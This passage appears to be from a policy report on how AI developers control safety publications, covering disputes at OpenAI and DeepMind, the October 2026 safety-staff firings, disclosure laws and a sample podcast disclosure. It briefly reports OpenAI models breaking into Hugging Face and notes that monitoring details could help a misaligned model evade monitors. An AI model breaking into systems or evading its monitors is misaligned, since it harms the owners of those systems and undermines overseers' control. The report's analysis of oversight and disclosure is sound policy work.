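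The departures are documented, but the reason for them is disputed. The memo's author partly concedes the critics' point that OpenAI's position affects how it handles bad news. Waiting to publish a problem until there is a solution may be responsible in a few cases, such as a security flaw, but it could delay a forecast of job losses for years, and it would never delay good news.

Similar complaints about OpenAI go back further. Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of human-level AI and growing influence by "the communications and lobbying wings" over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had no access to what happened privately among the company's leaders. Another Fortune (2024) article reported that around half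 of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months. That figure does not measure how many left over what they were allowed to publish.

At Google DeepMind, the complaints concerned a formal process. Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025) carried a *Financial Times* report in which seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes further details, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a frequent need to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all current chatbots, and Google researchers published it in 2017.)

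DeepMind responded, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, that researchers learn early from the process what they will be able to publish, so they don't waste effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports an outside objection that the restrictions would slow progress in AI.

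That objection is about inventions, and keeping an invention from competitors has little to do with whether DeepMind's safety claims are credible. The report's account of papers about Gemini is more relevant. Three former researchers said the company was especially reluctant to share papers that made Gemini look bad beside competing models. If they are right, DeepMind's published comparisons will make Gemini look better than it is even if each one is accurate, much as the published antidepressant trials made the drugs look more effective than they were.

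In principle, an outsider could tell the two motives apart by looking at which papers the reviewers blocked. A rule meant to protect trade secrets should block flattering papers about as often as unflattering ones that reveal as much. But this comparison would require a list of the papers that reviewers delayed or refused, and the reports about OpenAI and DeepMind contain only recollections.

### The October 2026 dismissals

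On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for the outside review by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information.

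They replied a week later with an open letter to the company's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny acting outside their jobs and deny being the source of a September leak about OpenAI's Astra model. They say that the firings have frightened former colleagues and could become a pretext for giving outside evaluators less access. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ:

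| Person | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the person | The person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked trade secrets | He never shared any, and removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Wang | Reading an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

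OpenAI has explained the firings to the press in general terms. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told ABC News (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) that the matter was a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

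OpenAI's public vagueness is weak evidence for either side, because a company with a bad case would say little, but one with a good case might do the same to protect former employees' privacy or the information at issue. Privacy is a much worse reason for withholding the details from the people concerned, which Korbak says OpenAI did. But his account is the only evidence of that, and OpenAI may have had legal reasons to put nothing in writing.

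The central disagreement seems to be about how clear the rules were. OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies". Korbak and colleagues write that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time" and that they followed the norms of the time. Both could be partly right, for example, if a general policy on confidential information was clear but nobody had worked out how it applied to an invited investigator. Dated copies of the policy and the messages Korbak sent would probably settle Korbak's case, but they would not settle Wang's, which concerns an email inbox and has no obvious connection to outside evaluators. The differences between the three cases fit OpenAI's claim that the problem was wider than METR, though Wang suspects that all three reasons were pretexts.

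The employees OpenAI fired are probably not whistleblowers in law, although Congressman Greg Casar wrote that the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explains that California law protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company. It does not protect those who disclose information to the press or to a private body such as METR, and Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't. An employee who sees a danger therefore depends on the employer's permission to get an independent expert's opinion.

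Some evidence suggests that OpenAI does not punish all open disagreement. According to the letter, 394 of its employees had signed a public petition about slowing down frontier AI, and the three authors say OpenAI's culture used to encourage dissent. The company also told staff that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The authors had feared that the firings would end the work with METR, but OpenAI still included METR in its November pilot, though apparently on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

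It is harder to learn whether the firings made other staff more cautious, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to tell a reporter. Any such caution matters for outside reviews. METR and Redwood spent six days reviewing the Hugging Face incident, and their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for fixing the problems. With so little time, investigators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who isn't sure what counts as speaking too much will probably volunteer less.

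### Anthropic and Meta

The evidence about Anthropic differs because it consists mostly of the company's own terms. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but it has agreed in advance to let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. A permission like that protects staff better than an understanding with a manager, because both sides can later check what it allowed.

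eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* contrasts OpenAI's reported caution about economic harm with the warnings of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI could automate much white-collar work. The contrast shows that the two companies' leaders send different messages. It doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers are freer, because a paper predicting large job losses would support what their chief executive already says. A paper that contradicted Amodei, perhaps by finding that job losses will be small or that a favourite safeguard does not work, would be a better test. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation *All-In* discussed, made his warning about the end of the decade widely known by posting it as he left Anthropic, so it says little about what he could have published as an employee.

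Meta's best-known dispute over internal research predates today's AI models. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The company, then called Facebook, replied that the press had misrepresented the research. It deserves some credit for studying the harm, but the public learned of the results through the leak.

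Public complaints are a poor way to rank the four companies. OpenAI has had the most, but it has also had more press attention than most companies. A company whose staff never complain publicly may have light rules, or rules that stop them from complaining.

### Five questions about independence

These disputes suggest five questions to ask about any publication that a developer owns or pays for. The first two, raised by TBPN's sale, are who appoints and dismisses the editor and who controls the budget. The third, raised by the DeepMind embargo, is who can delay or veto a piece. A delay can do nearly as much damage as a veto when developers replace their models within months. The fourth is whether anyone records refusals. A dated list of refusals, with reasons, would have settled much of the argument over OpenAI's economists. The fifth, raised by the October firings, is whether staff may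 speak outside the company.

| Question | TBPN | A developer's research blog | A developer's podcast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and dismisses the editor? | OpenAI, as owner, and its announced promise does not mention the hosts' jobs | The developer | The developer, which chooses the host |
| Who controls the budget? | OpenAI, once the advertising ends | The developer | The developer |
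| Who can delay or veto? | OpenAI has promised to leave editorial decisions alone, and the show is live | Managers, reportedly for six months with some DeepMind papers | Presumably the developer, which can edit a recording before release |
| Does anyone record refusals? | OpenAI's announcement does not mention it | Readers see only what passed review | Listeners hear only what stayed in |
| May staff speak outside? | The hosts speak in public daily, but also help with OpenAI's communications | Only within limits, which were in dispute at OpenAI in October | An outside host has more freedom than a guest from the staff |

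TBPN has a real advantage over the other two on the third question. Its hosts can criticise OpenAI immediately, whereas a staff researcher would have to get a post approved first. But the answers to the first two questions limit that freedom's value over several years. An owner who never interferes with an episode can still replace the hosts or cut the budget, and the hosts know it. Google DeepMind's podcast has some protection because its presenter, Hannah Fry, has a career elsewhere and would lose less than an employee would by falling out with the company.

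A developer's control over a publication should be judged against how the publication is presented. Few readers would expect a company's research blog to be independent of the company. TBPN's owner has promised independence, so viewers who believe the promise may trust the hosts too much when they discuss OpenAI. Even a host with complete editorial freedom can be wrong, or can share the industry's outlook so fully that nobody needs to interfere.

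Even so, a veto harms the public most when it applies to the research blog. If TBPN ignored a break-in by an OpenAI model, its viewers could still read about it in a newspaper. But if OpenAI or DeepMind refuses to publish an experiment on an unreleased model, nobody outside the company can repeat it, and few people will know it took place.

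## Rules for disclosure and editorial independence

No American law requires an AI developer to publish every safety test it runs or gives its researchers a right to publish findings that their managers have blocked. But once a developer says something in public, four sets of rules may apply. Which ones apply depends more on what the statement is about than on whether it appeared in a system card or on a podcast.

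| Rule | Statements covered | Who enforces it | Penalty | Does it reach a podcast or blog post? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk from the developer's models, or about how it manages that risk | The state's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, the law names no medium |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The state's Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Yes, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York |
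| Federal advertising law | Deceptive claims that promote a product, and promotion that hides a payment or other tie | The Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order to stop, with fines mainly for breaking an order or a specific rule | Only if it promotes a product |
| Federal securities law | False or misleading ones that would matter to investors | The SEC, prosecutors and investors who lost money | Fines, damages based on investors' losses, and prison for deliberate fraud | Yes, if investors could be expected to rely on it |

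### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it bans all of them from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies also must not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own published safety frameworks.

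The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a developer would break the law by inventing a frightening test result to attract attention or by denying a real one. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. A company could therefore be liable under this law if an executive falsely told a podcast that its model could not help make a biological weapon, but not if the executive falsely said that chatbots do teenagers no harm.

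The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An analysis by the California Assembly lists this exemption among the late changes to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The exemption would make many of the disputed statements hard to punish. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", when its private estimate was just below two. The ban could apply because the statement concerned a threshold in the company's own framework, but Anthropic could answer that it was literally true and that its staff believed it.

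It is also unclear whose words on TBPN count as OpenAI's. Sam Altman would presumably be speaking for OpenAI if he appeared on the show. The hosts' own opinions are a harder case, because the more independent the hosts really are, the weaker the argument that OpenAI is making the statement.

A company's employees are the people most likely to notice when it makes a false statement. SB 53 lets employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents report violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and forbids the developer from retaliating. A safety tester could therefore report an executive who misdescribed her results on a podcast. Late changes to the bill removed this protection for contractors, according to a second analysis from the California Legislature.

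SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and to explain how far outsiders were involved. They can do this in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why. For models in internal use, they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Late changes to the bill removed those assessments from the public disclosure requirements, so the public learns least about internally used models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to test.

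In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, considered its narrowness a mistake. The law requires developers to report an incident if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is some evidence that the company took the incident seriously, although stricter rules would also bind its competitors.

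New York's law is close to California's. The New York Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the ban on false statements and the good-faith exemption, and rules out private lawsuits. The two laws differ mostly in enforcement. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in New York's financial regulator can also write detailed rules, which California's agency mostly cannot. The office could, for example, specify what a developer must tell readers about a redaction.

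Illinois has gone further on outside checks. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

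These state laws may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI rules, and a Senate draft from September would also override them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would, in exchange, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Unless it included a similar ban on false statements, a new federal law could strengthen public control over models while weakening control over what developers say about them.

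### Advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Its Endorsement Guides explain that people who recommend a product must clearly disclose any tie to the seller that their audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight the audience gives the recommendation. Payment, employment and free products can count as such ties. The FTC's 2015 policy on native advertising, meaning paid content made to look like the editorial content around it, requires a label if people might not otherwise recognise it as an advertisement. On a podcast, the host should say the disclosure aloud.

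Under the FTC's endorsement rules, Anthropic and a podcaster it paid to praise Claude could both be liable if listeners weren't told about the payment. A TBPN host who recommended ChatGPT should likewise mention who owns the show. But these rules concern promotion, so a podcaster paid by a developer to argue that voluntary safety rules are enough might not be advertising a product and probably wouldn't have to disclose the payment. This gap is large because the developer may gain more from lighter regulation than from a few extra subscriptions.

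A developer's own blog rarely needs an endorsement label, because readers can see who publishes it. The general ban on deception still applies to factual claims that help sell a model, including claims about its safety.

The FTC's first response is often mild. In 2016, the department store Lord & Taylor settled charges that it had paid 50 fashion influencers to post photographs of themselves in the same dress, and paid a magazine for an article, without making sure readers knew about the payments. The company promised not to do it again and paid no fine. A company that breaks such a promise can be fined about $53,000 per violation, at 2025 rates.

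### Securities law after Anthropic's listing

Since listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic has had to file regular reports with the SEC, including an annual one on its main risks. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 financial year and obtained $8.2 billion, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*

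Strong penalties have not always produced informative filings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Many of the passages were generic or gave no details of what the company was doing about the risk. A vague warning takes little effort to write and helps protect a company from lawsuits, because a company that has listed every conceivable danger can later claim to have warned investors. But most of these companies only use AI, while Anthropic will have to explain risks that are central to its business.

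The law also covers less formal statements. The SEC's main fraud rule bars a company from making false or misleading statements of important facts, in any medium, in connection with the buying or selling of shares. In 2018, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle. An executive's misleading remark on a podcast could be treated the same way if it would matter to investors. The rule also applies to shares that a company sells privately, as OpenAI has done, though private companies don't have to file annual reports.

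In 2024, the US Supreme Court decided that a company does not break a federal securities fraud rule merely by saying nothing about an important fact, but can break it by leaving out a fact that listeners need in order not to be misled by what it did say. Suppose a model passed three safety tests and failed a fourth. If the company discussed none of them on its podcast, it would probably be safe under this rule. If it presented the three passes as evidence that the model was safe, leaving out the failure could make the statement misleading. The rule can therefore apply to selective reporting, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep safety tests off the podcast.

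Securities law also covers only facts that matter to investors, so harm to the public that would not affect the business may fall outside it. Congress has protected forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, except in an initial public offering, so executives are fairly free to speculate about the next decade.

In November, Anthropic amended its listing documents to acknowledge that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, in franker wording than its August report had used. Securities law may explain the change, but so may METR's own estimate, which was public by then.

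### What other fields have tried

Laws against false statements do little about true but incomplete ones, or about owners who influence a publication without leaving evidence. Attempts to deal with these problems in medicine, pollution research, newspapers and social media research have had mixed success.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors introduced a standard form for disclosing conflicts of interest in 2009. Authors list payments, shares, patents and other interests, mostly from the previous three years. Journals rarely check the answers. In 2018, José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, resigned after reporters found that he had failed to disclose millions of dollars in company payments in dozens of articles. The reporters could check because a US law requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors, and the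 payments are listed in a public database. No such database covers AI companies' payments to researchers or podcasters.

Technology research has the disclosure forms but not the database. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people the company has funded, but they could find only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's money. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since some people publish nothing from a grant and others publish several papers. The more telling finding is that some authors named a company as a funder and then declared no competing interests. These authors seem to have thought the money didn't count, so a form for AI researchers should ask about specific ties, such as free use of a model, and not just whether they have a conflict.

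**Trial registration.** Researchers who register a trial must name their main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to replace a disappointing result with a better one. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register, only two (8%) did.

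Registration probably explains part of this fall. In 12 of the 25 later trials, a heart-related outcome other than the main one improved significantly, so about half could have looked successful if the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results. But this before-and-after comparison has no control group, and standard treatment had also improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add anything.

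Registering a trial does not guarantee that its results will be reported. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) studied about 4,200 trials whose results were legally due on the American register. Only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, and the government had not fined anyone.

An AI developer could similarly register its safety tests before running them, along with the scores that would count as dangerous. Outsiders could then count the missing results, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. Much useful testing starts when somebody notices odd behaviour and follows it up, and a strict register might discourage that. Letting staff add tests later, with dates and reasons, would keep most of the benefit.

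The Health Effects Institute, an American research body founded in 1980, gets its core funding jointly from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee chooses the research and a separate one reviews the results, and the sponsors cannot veto publication.

The Health Effects Institute's best-known success concerned two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on them when it set strict new limits in 1997, and industry groups demanded the data. The Harvard researchers who ran one of the studies had promised participants confidentiality. They and the owners of the other study's data gave access to a new team selected by the institute instead of publishing the records. In 2000, the team reported that the original findings held up. The institute has also published findings that favored industry. In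 2002, researchers it had funded found that a problem with standard statistical software had inflated their estimate of how much daily pollution raises deaths. The corrected figure was a third to a half lower.

A research group funded by Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW alone has a much worse reputation. It paid for a 2014 experiment in which monkeys breathed exhaust from a Volkswagen that was rigged to pollute less in laboratory tests than on the road. Two examples can't prove that joint funding made the difference, but a funder with the opposite interest makes it riskier for either side to pressure the researchers. A similar group for AI would need money from a government or insurers as well as developers, and it would have to work much faster than the particle reanalysis, which took about three years.

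Meta let a group of academics study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The academics took no payment from Meta and had the final say over their papers. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project from outside, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model. The experiments' designs needed Meta's approval, and Meta's staff handled the raw data, so the academics could only ask about things they knew existed.

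The project had also preregistered its plans, but this did not prevent a serious problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study period. They compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. The academics' papers did not disclose the measures at publication, so editors and reviewers couldn't take them into account. The academics controlled the text of their papers, but this could not make up for Meta's control over the platform they were studying.

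**Newspaper agreements.** When Rupert Murdoch's News Corp bought the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007, it agreed to a committee of five outsiders who had to approve the hiring and firing of the top editors. The next spring, the managing editor resigned under pressure from the new owners, and the committee learned of it only after the decision. It objected, but he still left. TBPN's promise from OpenAI is weaker, since outsiders have not seen the terms and no known committee would complain if OpenAI broke it. Because the *Journal* agreement was public, people knew that the owners had sidestepped it, which suggests that publishing OpenAI's terms would be useful.

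### Proposals for AI evaluators

METR is in much the same position as the Facebook academics. It can reach its own conclusions but needs a developer's permission to see the evidence. The terms on which it published in 2026 varied a lot.

| METR publication | What the developer could remove | What METR told readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report, on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No developer had to approve the report, but it left out some supporting context | That context was missing, without marking every place |
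| August investigation at OpenAI | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | How much the redactions mattered |
| October review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | Anything, up to the whole review | That Anthropic had removed nothing |
| November publications on Anthropic | Non-public information | When Anthropic had redacted something, and whether the findings depended on it |

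The Frontier Risk Report had the strongest terms, because four competing companies gave METR private information without getting a right to approve what it wrote. But readers of that report can't tell exactly which passages lost their supporting evidence. The November terms gave Anthropic more power to redact, but readers learned more about how it used that power. A good agreement would combine the Frontier Risk Report's limits on company control with the November terms' disclosure about redactions.

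Charnock and colleagues propose disclosure rules for embedded assessments, in which outsiders review a developer with roughly the access of an employee. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and control its content. The developer could correct errors and redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would state whether each redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its plan for each recommendation or its reasons for rejecting it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed similar limits on redaction, with exceptions for security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and other companies' confidential information.

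The commercial exception could let developers withhold much of what the rule would otherwise require them to disclose, because almost any embarrassing detail about how a developer trains its models is also commercially sensitive. The evaluator's statement about whether a redaction matters is therefore the more important protection, since it helps readers even when the redaction is justified. If they learn that a reassuring conclusion depends on redacted material, they can at least give it less weight.

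Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings while still disclosing that a review took place and when. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. The unravelling argument suggests that readers would suspect the worst about a blocked report, but the experiments on silence suggest that many would not. With the clause, readers would at least know that a report was missing. To protect evaluators from subtler pressure, Charnock and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, disclosure of financial ties, and no payments that depend on the result.

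Other proposals concern what developers should publish themselves. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest questions about models that staff use for important work inside the company:

- How do the model's abilities differ from those of public models, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models does it use?
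- Which tasks does it do, for how long does it work without human direction, and what proportion of its changes to training systems does a human expert review?
- Which safeguards are in place, and has anyone tried to get the model past them?
- How many employees can use it, and what are they forbidden to do with it?

Most of these questions have short factual answers that a developer could repeat in the same form every quarter. This repetition would help readers notice when an answer changed or disappeared. SB 53 already requires private summaries of the risks from internal use, so the new burden would mainly be publishing some of the information.

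CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American states on publishing safety frameworks, despite federal opposition. There is less agreement on how governments should check what developers publish. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California needs more people and organisations able to test developers' claims. The report also sets a good example of disclosure by noting in its list of contributors that one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the state agency that receives reports under SB 53.

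### Objections to disclosure duties

Disclosure can make AI less safe. A description of how a developer monitors its models could help attackers, or help a misaligned model that read it evade the monitors. In the paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This avoids most of the danger, but the public then has to trust the people who saw the details. California's requirement to keep the unredacted text for five years helps a little, because someone with the power to demand the text could later check whether the developer had redacted it honestly.

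Commercial secrecy is a valid objection to some disclosures but not others. A competitor could learn from the share of computing power that a company devotes to its internal models, and might speed up its own work in response. Charnock and colleagues propose delayed disclosure and rounded figures for such cases. But much of what listeners need to know, such as whether the press office could cut an interview, is useless to a competitor, so a company that calls it a trade secret probably has another reason for withholding it.

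Free speech law limits what American governments can demand of AI developers. Courts give less protection to companies' statements about their products than to political speech, and none to misleading advertising. The boundary between commercial and other speech is disputed. In 2002, California's highest court ruled that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, because the company was describing its own business to potential customers. A developer's blog post about safety might well count too. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and misinformation, because the law forced them to speak on contested subjects.

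A duty to name who paid for and approved an episode is therefore easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion about the chance of catastrophe. A law ordering OpenAI to stay out of TBPN's editorial decisions would be even harder to defend, because the government would be regulating how a publication is run. Editorial independence will probably have to come from contracts and published promises, though a company that lied about such a promise might face action for deception.

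Some forms of disclosure take more effort than others. A spoken statement takes almost none, whereas evaluators who work inside a company take up the time of its best safety staff. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026, which is a modest burden. Continuous reviews would be a much larger one, but they are normal in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. A shortage of qualified evaluators may be a larger problem, and a legal duty to hire one could lead companies to choose cheap, undemanding firms.

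The most troubling objection is that liability makes honest developers say less. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the safest response to the ban on misleading statements is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, particularly when the speaker's view is unpopular. The good-faith exemption should help, but a lawyer may still advise silence because a company has to pay for its defence even if it wins.

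Nike's case shows that this can happen. When it settled in 2003 for $1.5 million, the company announced that it would not publish its latest corporate responsibility report and would keep limiting its public appearances in California. About two years later, in 2005, it published a new report and, for the first time, a list of the factories that made its products. Nike thus released more checkable information after facing liability, although public pressure on the company had also continued throughout.

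SB 53 requires AI developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, so they cannot avoid the subject entirely. But podcasts and interviews are voluntary, and developers might move their frank discussions into documents edited by lawyers and give the general public only cheerful generalities. To reduce this danger, enforcement should focus on false statements of fact, such as an incorrect count of the tests a company ran, and leave executives room to make predictions that turn out to be wrong.

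### A disclosure statement for a podcast episode

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, makes a podcast episode about the risks of its newest model. The host could begin like this:

> Larkfield makes the model we discuss today, and it paid for this episode. Our guest runs the company's safety tests and owns Larkfield shares. Larkfield chose the guest. I chose the questions, but Larkfield's lawyers and press office could cut anything. They cut four minutes about a security flaw that engineers are still fixing, and the guest's view that the risk is low depends partly on that fix. Larkfield ran 14 tests for dangerous abilities on this model, and we discuss three. Two of the others gave more worrying results. Summaries of all 14 are on the episode page. An outside evaluator reviewed five of the tests, in a review Larkfield could not change, and thinks the company understates the risk of cyberattacks.

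This takes less than a minute to read aloud. On Larkfield's own podcast, no American law would require most of it.

| Known problem | What the statement does about it | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A logo doesn't show who controlled the content | Names who chose the guest and questions and who could make cuts | The host may still avoid subjects that would annoy the company |
| Listeners can't see what the company removed | Gives the length, subject and importance of the cut | They have to take the company's word for its contents |
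| The company discusses only its good results | Gives the total number of tests and mentions the worse ones | Tests that Larkfield chose not to run, and failed attempts at a safeguard |
| Listeners have no unbiased advice | Reports the evaluator's disagreement aloud | The evaluator saw only five tests, and needed permission to see those |
| People see a clip without its source | Nothing | Larkfield could put its name on the video, but the rest would be lost |

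The sentence about the 14 tests is probably the most useful. Without it, a listener who heard about three good results would have little reason to suspect that there were others, and leaving those out would be legal and almost impossible to detect. The sentence is a factual claim by Larkfield about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the company had really run 20 tests and left out the six worst, the claim could break SB 53, and an employee who knew could report it to the Attorney General.

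The evaluator's disagreement should also come before the interview, as it does here, so that every listener hears some unbiased advice. Listeners learn from it to be most careful when the guest discusses cyberattacks, which they wouldn't learn from a general warning about Larkfield's commercial interest.

Larkfield could still game the statement by running several trivial tests to make the total look impressive, or by choosing an evaluator who seldom objects. The host could also read the same text so often that regular listeners stopped paying attention. Changing the statement for each episode and limiting it to facts that vary, such as how many minutes were cut, would help with this last problem.
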